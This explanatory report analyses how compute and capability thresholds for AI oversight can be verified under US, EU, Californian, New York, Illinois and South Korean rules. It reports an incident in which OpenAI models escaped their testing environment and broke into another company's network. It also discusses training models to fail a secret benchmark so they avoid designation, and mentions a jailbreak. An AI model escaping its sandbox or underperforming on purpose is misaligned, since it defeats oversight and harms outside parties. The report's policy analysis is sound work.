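# Verifying government oversight tiers for advanced AI: training compute and capability thresholds

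## What the thresholds are and what there is to verify

Governments in the United States, the European Union and South Korea sort advanced AI models and their developers into oversight tiers. Each tier is a set of duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents, that applies to every model or developer on one side of a threshold. Most are compute thresholds, which a model crosses once its training has used more than a fixed amount of computation. A capability threshold depends instead on what the model can do, such as how well it can find and exploit weaknesses in software. For both kinds, the developer holds most of the evidence about where a model falls, and how far anyone outside the company can check is an open question.

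The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines "verification" broadly as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. The board thinks outsiders can verify some things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where the chips are, and whether the developer follows its stated safety procedures. Many properties of a model are hard for even its developers to verify, because the methods for interpreting its inner workings are still inadequate.

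### Training compute

An AI model consists of a very large number of numerical values, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, computers repeatedly run data through the model and adjust the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; by the same analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

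Heim and Koessler (2024) give a worked example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). At that rate, about 53,000 A100s would need a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and ten times as many would need a week to reach 10^26, the figure in most of the other laws. Real training runs achieve only a share of a chip's peak speed, known as utilisation, so they need more chips or more time. Developers therefore train on clusters, which are thousands of chips wired together in a data centre, and bills and logs usually count chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour).

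Some people, including lawyers, confuse total operations with operations per second. South Korea's threshold is a total of 10^26 floating-point operations, but ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a law firm's guide, gives it as 10^26 floating-point operations per second. Reaching that speed would take roughly 320 billion A100s.

### Why governments chose compute

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, give six reasons for using compute as a trigger, and the Institute for Law and AI's article gives a similar list. The most important reason, which Heim and Koessler say is also the most disputed, is that models' abilities have tracked the compute used to train them. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, which measures the errors in its predictions. Models with lower loss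 tend to be able to do more, but ability improves less smoothly than loss. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much compute a run will use from the model's design and the quantity of data, and has good reason to because the chips are expensive. A regulator can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate.

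Cost is another reason. Heim and Koessler roughly estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million in chip rental and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. They call their assumed rental price optimistic, and the estimates exclude staff and every experiment before the final run. Even at these low estimates, a threshold at that level exempts most universities and start-ups, at least until chips get cheaper.

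Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, but might lower a model's test score without making it much less capable. This is a sound answer to the worry that companies will train just under the threshold. It does not address a company that trains as planned and reports a smaller number, because misreporting does not weaken the model.

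The case for compute as a guard against misreporting rests on the remaining reason, that outsiders can verify it. By outsiders, Heim and Koessler mean compute providers, the companies that rent out chips. A provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design or its training data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that large clusters are hard to hide and that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. But Heim and Koessler describe outside verification as a possibility and an ideal, and the possibility is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because it is then its own provider. Of the six reasons, this one most needs testing against what authorities actually do.

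In both papers, a compute threshold only picks out models for closer scrutiny, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given level of ability requires. Heim and Koessler compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the systemic risks of its service. The user count is a poor measure of how harmful a platform is, but the regulator can use it to decide which platforms to examine.

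### Capability thresholds

The reasoning behind a compute threshold is that compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the errors add up. A capability threshold is based on ability, so it relies only on the correlation between ability and risk. For example, a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

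Capabilities are hard to measure. Evaluators cannot test a model before it exists, so a capability threshold comes too late to govern most of the training. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, can go out of date quickly. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model may therefore score low because it is weak or because the evaluator put too little effort into elicitation.

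Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds to select models for thorough evaluation, then apply capability thresholds to the results to determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. They also propose that crude measures should trigger duties that cost little and can be reversed, while more exact measures can trigger heavier ones.

### The thresholds in law

The table is current as of December 2026. The New York and Illinois statutes have been enacted but do not take effect until the start of 2027.

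| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Duty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | Notify the authority; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model and its hardware secure | European Commission |
| California (SB 53) | Training compute above 10^26 operations; extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; submit assessments of catastrophic risk; report critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General for penalties |
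| New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | Training compute above 10^26 operations; extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General for penalties |
| Illinois (SB 315, from the start of 2027) | Status as a "large frontier developer" | Duties similar to those in California and New York, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | State of Illinois, with private auditors |
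| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, all three together | Identify, assess and reduce risks; maintain a system of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| United States, federal (Executive Order 14409) | Performance on a classified benchmark of cyber ability | None compulsory; a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Director of the National Security Agency |

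The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of those in California, New York and South Korea. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the EU threshold but not the other three. It could still fall into the US federal tier, which depends on cyber ability regardless of training compute. The compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2023, and at that rate it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months.

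Some of California's four duties, summarised in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), apply only to large developers. A developer is covered if it crosses the compute threshold, and counts as large if its revenue is also high enough. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This simplifies verification because accountants and tax authorities already examine revenue, although a developer must still cross the compute threshold before its revenue matters. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois's audit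 requirement, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), is the first of its kind in a US state law.

South Korea's law has been in force since 22 January 2026. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the draft decree combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with further criteria for the science minister to set. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists the three criteria now in use. Two of them are matters of judgement, so an exact count of FLOP could rule a model out of the Korean tier but could not alone establish that it belongs there. For at least a year, the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines, except after serious harm such as a loss of life.

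The federal order of June 2026 is the only entry with a threshold based on capability. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading it as a mandatory licensing scheme. This reverses Heim and Koessler's rule of proportion, because capability, the measure closest to the risk, triggers no compulsory duty. Because the benchmark is classified, nobody outside the government and the companies it chooses to inform can repeat the measurement.

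### Four separate questions

"Can anyone check the tier?" is really four questions, and the evidence that answers one of them may be useless for another.

1. *Is the declared amount right?* A declared run is a training run that the developer has reported to the authority. For a run of 10^27 FLOP an error of 30 per cent changes nothing. But a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that really took 1.2 × 10^25 has left the European tier by understating the total by a quarter.
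2. *Are there undeclared runs?* These are runs that a developer should have reported and did not. There is no figure to check, so the authority has to look for computing activity that no report explains.
3. *Is the capability claim right?* A developer may say that its model cannot do something dangerous and be wrong, through dishonesty or through weak elicitation.
4. *Are the duties of the tier being carried out?* A company can sit in the correct tier, publish its safety framework on time and then ignore it.

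An inspector could confirm the compute used in every declared training run and still miss an undeclared cluster. Finding every cluster would not be enough either, because the same chips that train models also run them for customers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that, for a widely used model, the compute used to answer users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A data centre's total activity therefore reveals little about training unless someone can also establish how the company divided it between training and serving customers.

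### What access each kind of check needs

Reporting requires no access, since the developer just submits a statement to the authority. All six regimes rely to some degree on the developer's own statements, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board states plainly that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. A report still has some value, because it commits the developer to a claim that later evidence can contradict.

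An audit gives an outside party access to a company's records. The auditor can compare the declared figure with cluster logs and invoices, and can interview engineers. Audits suit questions about declared amounts and duties. They can uncover an undeclared run only if the records cover every chip the company owns or rents, and the company usually supplies those records.

External evaluation, meaning testing by someone other than the developer, requires access to the model, and how much the tester learns depends on how deep that access is. An ordinary user account allows little more than prompting, while Heim and Koessler think a comprehensive evaluation should involve training the model further to draw out its abilities. Even an evaluator with complete access to the model may not know how much compute was used to train it.

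Continuous monitoring measures the work as it happens instead of relying on later records, and it requires standing access to the chips or their operators. The UN board describes tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that could send readings to a distant inspector, though these devices cannot show what the chips are calculating. Monitoring is the most direct way to look for undeclared runs, but it is also the most intrusive of the four, and several of the devices it would need are not yet in use.

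Employees already have the access that outsiders lack, which is why the UN board counts whistleblower protection as a verification method, alongside audits, software and hardware. California's law includes such protections. Where an authority has no monitoring, an employee who comes forward may be its best chance of learning about an undeclared training run.

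## The US federal government: from a compute rule to a classified capability test

Two presidents have set up federal oversight tiers for advanced AI, one based on training compute and the other on capability. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the government once a model's training compute passed a published figure. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, sorts models by their performance on a classified test of hacking ability and has no compute threshold. Participation is voluntary for developers.

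### The compute rule of 2023

The 2023 order applied to "dual-use foundation models", defined in the Federal Register (2023) as widely applicable models that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. Officials could not apply that definition to a model that did not exist yet, so the order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and set temporary ones itself. Reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) counted, a developer could not avoid reporting by switching number formats. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

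Companies above these thresholds had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to state who owned and held the model's parameters, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. Compute determined who had to report, but the order did not specifically ask for a FLOP total, so a company could have answered every listed item without giving one.

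Under the order, only owners of large clusters had to report an actual quantity of computing power. They had to disclose each cluster's existence, location and total capacity. The duty covered machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI training chip when the order appeared, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. These would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The order didn't specify a number format, so the exact threshold is uncertain. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold if that format counted.

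The legal basis for all of these reports was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence. A separate part of the order, which relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, directed the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer rules for cloud providers. Under these rules, US providers would report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model. Foreign companies reselling US cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of payment sources and IP addresses.

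### What the government collected, and what it proposed

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau then proposed to make the reporting regular by amending its existing rules on surveys of the defence industry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The full proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

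Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. The bureau left biological models for a separate survey.

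The bureau also changed some of the technical definitions. It specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, counts as two operations. It also excluded the higher peak speeds that chipmakers quote for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Either choice can change a total by a factor of two, so if a regulator leaves them open, honest companies could report different numbers for the same work.

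For clusters, the bureau's proposed rule raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. A cluster wired at 200 gigabits per second would have been reportable under the order but not under the proposed rule. However, a company could no longer avoid reporting by spreading a tightly linked cluster over two sites.

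The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It added that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use, citing a public survey of large models by the research institute Epoch AI. The government was therefore relying partly on outside estimates to describe its own tier.

### What officials could have checked

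The proposed rule gave companies 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and had no procedure for answers that were complete but false. The underlying statute, the Defense Production Act, allows the government under Section 705 to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony. The bureau therefore had a legal way to obtain the cluster logs and invoices that an auditor would want, but the proposed rule did not say when, or whether, it would use these powers.

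The cluster reports would have helped somewhat. Multiplying a cluster's peak speed by the length of a quarter gives a ceiling on the training it could have done. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, performs about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If its owner had reported no run above 10^26, officials would still have known that the cluster could have completed three such runs, and where to send an inspector. They would not have known whether it had spent the quarter answering customers' questions instead.

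A training run could also be reportable even if the cluster it ran on was not. About 90,000 H100s fell below the cluster threshold at 16-bit peak speed, yet at 40 per cent utilisation they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The mismatch was far greater for biological models, because 1,000 H100s could reach their threshold of 10^23 FLOP in about three days. A developer that wanted to hide a run could therefore have used machines that appeared in no report.

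Cloud providers could have supplied evidence independent of the developer, which is the advantage Heim and Koessler see in measuring compute. But the order's provisions covered only foreign customers, so a US company renting chips from a US provider would have reported on itself, with no matching report from the provider. Even for foreign customers, the temporary conditions required both a run above 10^26 operations and a cluster above the 10^20 threshold, so a customer who trained for longer on fewer chips would not have been reported.

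The public would not have seen the reports, because Section 705 forbids publication unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. But the threshold was public. A researcher could estimate a model's training compute from its size and data, as Epoch AI does, and ask why a company whose model seemed well over the threshold had not acknowledged it.

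The scheme ended before it could be tested. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The bureau never finalised its rule. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a later president could restart the surveys without new legislation.

### The capability test of 2026

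Executive Order 14409 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates each model after consulting other officials.

This tier is narrower than the one it replaced. The 2023 definition included biological weapons and evasion of human control, while the 2026 benchmark measures only cyber ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

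Everything that follows a designation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no minimum period. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The White House withdrew that draft on 21 May after the president reportedly worried that it would hold back US companies competing with Chinese ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

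The NSA can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, and the order gives the agency no power to demand one. The order also does not specify whether testers may train the model further or only send it prompts. If a developer does not provide the model, the government has no score for it, and the model's tier is unknown before release.

The timing leaves another gap, because the 30 days count back from a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. Five Democratic senators described the incident in a letter of 4 August (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A review tied to release can come too late to prevent this kind of harm, because the developer is already running the model before release.

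### How voluntary is it?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore cannot use that section to impose one, but they keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers within ten days.

On 12 June, by the senators' account, the department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreign employees in the United States. It cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June, the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the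 export controls. OpenAI also limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

The benchmark was not due until August, so the directive cannot have been based on the finished process. The directive shows that a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model has to consider what else the government might do. Conner (2026) goes further in *The Many Open Questions*, calling the new arrangement a de facto licensing system. That fairly describes the pressure on the largest companies but overstates the legal duties, because a developer that declines to submit a model breaks no rule in the order.

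The senators asked the administration which legal authorities it would use for future restrictions, how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and how a company could contest a decision. The order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so an affected company would have to seek a remedy under other laws.

### The unpublished framework

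The administration finished the voluntary framework on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, the White House went through it with technology companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies were a selected group and that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out.

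Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone can download and run it. The executive order has no such exemption, and its definition of a covered frontier model depends only on the benchmark. If the reports are right, the framework has given the tier a condition unrelated to capability, and outsiders cannot read how that condition is worded.

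The exemption is easier to defend by what open models can do now than on principle. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best US ones, so few of them may be near the threshold. But once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall them. If an open model did reach the threshold, a test before release would therefore be more useful than it is for a model that the developer can switch off. After release, a test is less useful for an open model than for a closed one, because outside researchers can study an open-weight model far more thoroughly than one they can only reach through a company's website.

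Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, pointed out in August that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI while many of its details stayed confidential. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained so on 13 October, when Conner listed basic unanswered questions: which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters for verification because a foreign testing body could provide a second opinion on a model's abilities.

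### Should the test be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. The usual one is that developers can train for a published benchmark. A model that has practised on the test questions gets a high score without becoming better at the underlying skill, so the score no longer measures that skill. When a test triggers oversight, a developer may instead want its model to score low to avoid designation. If it knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail those in particular while keeping its general hacking ability. Publishing a cyber benchmark may also reveal which weaknesses and methods of attack the government considers most dangerous.

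These reasons do less to justify keeping everything else secret. Only developers can train a model for the test, and the order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". That leaves out the public and any researchers officials do not choose to inform, although none of them could game the result. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process, but it does not require secrecy for the voluntary framework, which sets out how companies and officials deal with each other.

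More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They wrote that the government has a "fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its review process (quoted in Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). They also warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

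Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that led the coalition, had already compared AI oversight with bank regulation in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. It argued that outside auditors have to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison is useful because governments publish the capital rules that banks must meet but keep examiners' reports on individual banks confidential. For AI, the government could similarly publish the types of ability tested, the level that triggers designation and the kind of access that testers receive, while keeping the test tasks and each model's detailed results secret. Researchers could then use different tasks to compare a released model with the published level.

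That would still leave the official score unconfirmed. Suppose the NSA tests a model and finds it below the threshold. Without the tasks, the testing procedure or the result, an outsider cannot tell whether the model lacked the capability or the testers failed to elicit it, or estimate how often the agency is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI outputs purely on faith in institutions, and the same objection applies to a designation that outsiders cannot reproduce.

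One remedy is to give independent experts security clearance and let them repeat some of the tests. The senators asked whether third-party experts could take part in the benchmarking, in what capacity and under what legal authority. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Cleared experts could catch a careless test or a designation that the results do not support, though the process would still not be public.

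### The FRONTIER Act

Several bills in Congress would replace voluntary access with legal duties. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill returns to a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and adds revenue and spending tests, which cover the previous 36 months. The table is based on the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Companies in a higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

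| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Commerce Department reviews incident reports; federal and participating state attorneys general can sue |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | An independent auditor, hired by the developer, every year |
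| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give a licensed verifier continuing access | The verifier, which reports to the government at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act counts compute more strictly than the 2023 proposal did. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied its proposed duty to a training run, so a developer could argue that two runs on the same model were separate. Under the bill, a developer adds the compute used in the original run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each would total 1.2 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold.

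Its checking powers are also much stronger. An auditor must receive timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking, but it cannot make payment depend on the findings. Licensed verifiers have similar access and must describe any material limits on it. They must also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot revise a report before the government sees it.

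However, these powers concern safety practices and apply only once a company is in the relevant tier. The registration statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither it nor the public report on each model has to include training compute. If a developer wrongly decides that its largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations, it does not register or hire an auditor, and nobody with the right to look at its records does so.

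The spending tests reduce this problem because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is hard to miss and accountants can examine its books. But a company counts as a large developer only if it also passes the revenue test, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no yearly audit, however powerful its model.

The section on updating the thresholds would let the Commerce Department raise them but not lower them. That makes sense if training runs of 10^26 operations become ordinary, but less sense if better algorithms allow dangerous models to appear below the thresholds, as they could. The most important definition, that of a frontier developer, also contains a drafting error. It refers to a compute figure in "subsection (l)", but the definitions in that section are numbered, not lettered. The intended reference is probably the twelfth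 definition, which contains the 10^26 figure.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days unless renewed, and the developer could challenge the order at a hearing where the secretary would have to justify it. This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Each order would have to state its basis, which would give a company much more to contest than Anthropic had in June.

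### Proposals in the Senate

Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, is closer to the 2026 order but makes access compulsory. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced the bill on 21 July as a way to require secure testing before deployment. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. They would not need the government's approval or have to fix any problems the agency found, according to the law firm King & Spalding's analysis, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

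According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), NSA testers would get access to the model's weights (its parameters) and details of how it runs. The summary also lists a public registry of models and fines of at least $100,000 a day. With the weights, testers could train the model further instead of relying on prompts. That makes it harder for a developer to hide an ability, though 21 days is a short time to look for one. Introduction into commerce still triggers the requirement, so it could miss a model that a company uses only internally. An older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would instead put an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy.

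Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have also been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The choice of who runs the tests would matter far more under this bill than under the 2026 order, because a wrong result could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through.

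Another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce reporting requirements on certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The commission already takes companies to court for deceiving consumers, so it has experience proving that a company's statements are false. To prove that a statement about training compute or a model's abilities is false, it would still need the company's records or access to the model.

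## Counting training compute under the EU AI Act

The European Union still relies on the kind of compute threshold that the US federal government abandoned in 2025. To determine whether a model exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, its developer has to decide which operations count and then estimate their number.

### The legal test

The European tier formally depends on a model's capabilities. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

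Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

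Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued in July 2025. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer that disputes the presumption has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards as grounds for leaving the tier. The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that changes over time and considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a stronger case for leaving the tier each year.

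The threshold applies only to general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A model trained only to play chess or predict the weather is outside the rules. A model trained only on DNA is probably outside them too, although President Biden's order set a separate threshold for such models. This gap had little practical effect at first. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP in a survey that runs to mid-2025 and found none that developers had disclosed.

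### What "cumulative" includes

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the first and usually largest stage, on a huge body of data), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission's guidelines set a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions that may change.

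| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
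| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |

Synthetic data is data that an AI model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may not be able to distinguish that data from other public data. Read literally, this exception would let a developer reduce its compute total by publishing the data it generated.

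The list does not name reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and software adjusts its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. The compute used for the adjustments clearly counts, and the compute used for the attempts should also count under the general rule, because the model learns from them. Training a separate model to score the attempts does not count, and the Commission does not specify whether running that model does.

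Leaving out the compute used to generate attempts could make the total meaningless. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself (in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on it took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute.

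The most important exception is distillation, which means training a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger parent model. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments into which language models divide text) takes about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a parent with 405 billion parameters generates one trillion of those tokens, that adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total is then about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, even if training the parent took several times the threshold.

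### Models that another company modifies

When a developer continues to train its own model, even after release, the extra compute adds to the original total. Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high bar that most fine-tuning will not reach.

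Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the rule's one-third limit for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25. Another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without normally becoming responsible for the result, even though that is more than the threshold for a whole new model. If the company couldn't find or estimate the original figure, its limit would be a third of the threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier can therefore use more compute before becoming responsible when the original developer is open about how much it used.

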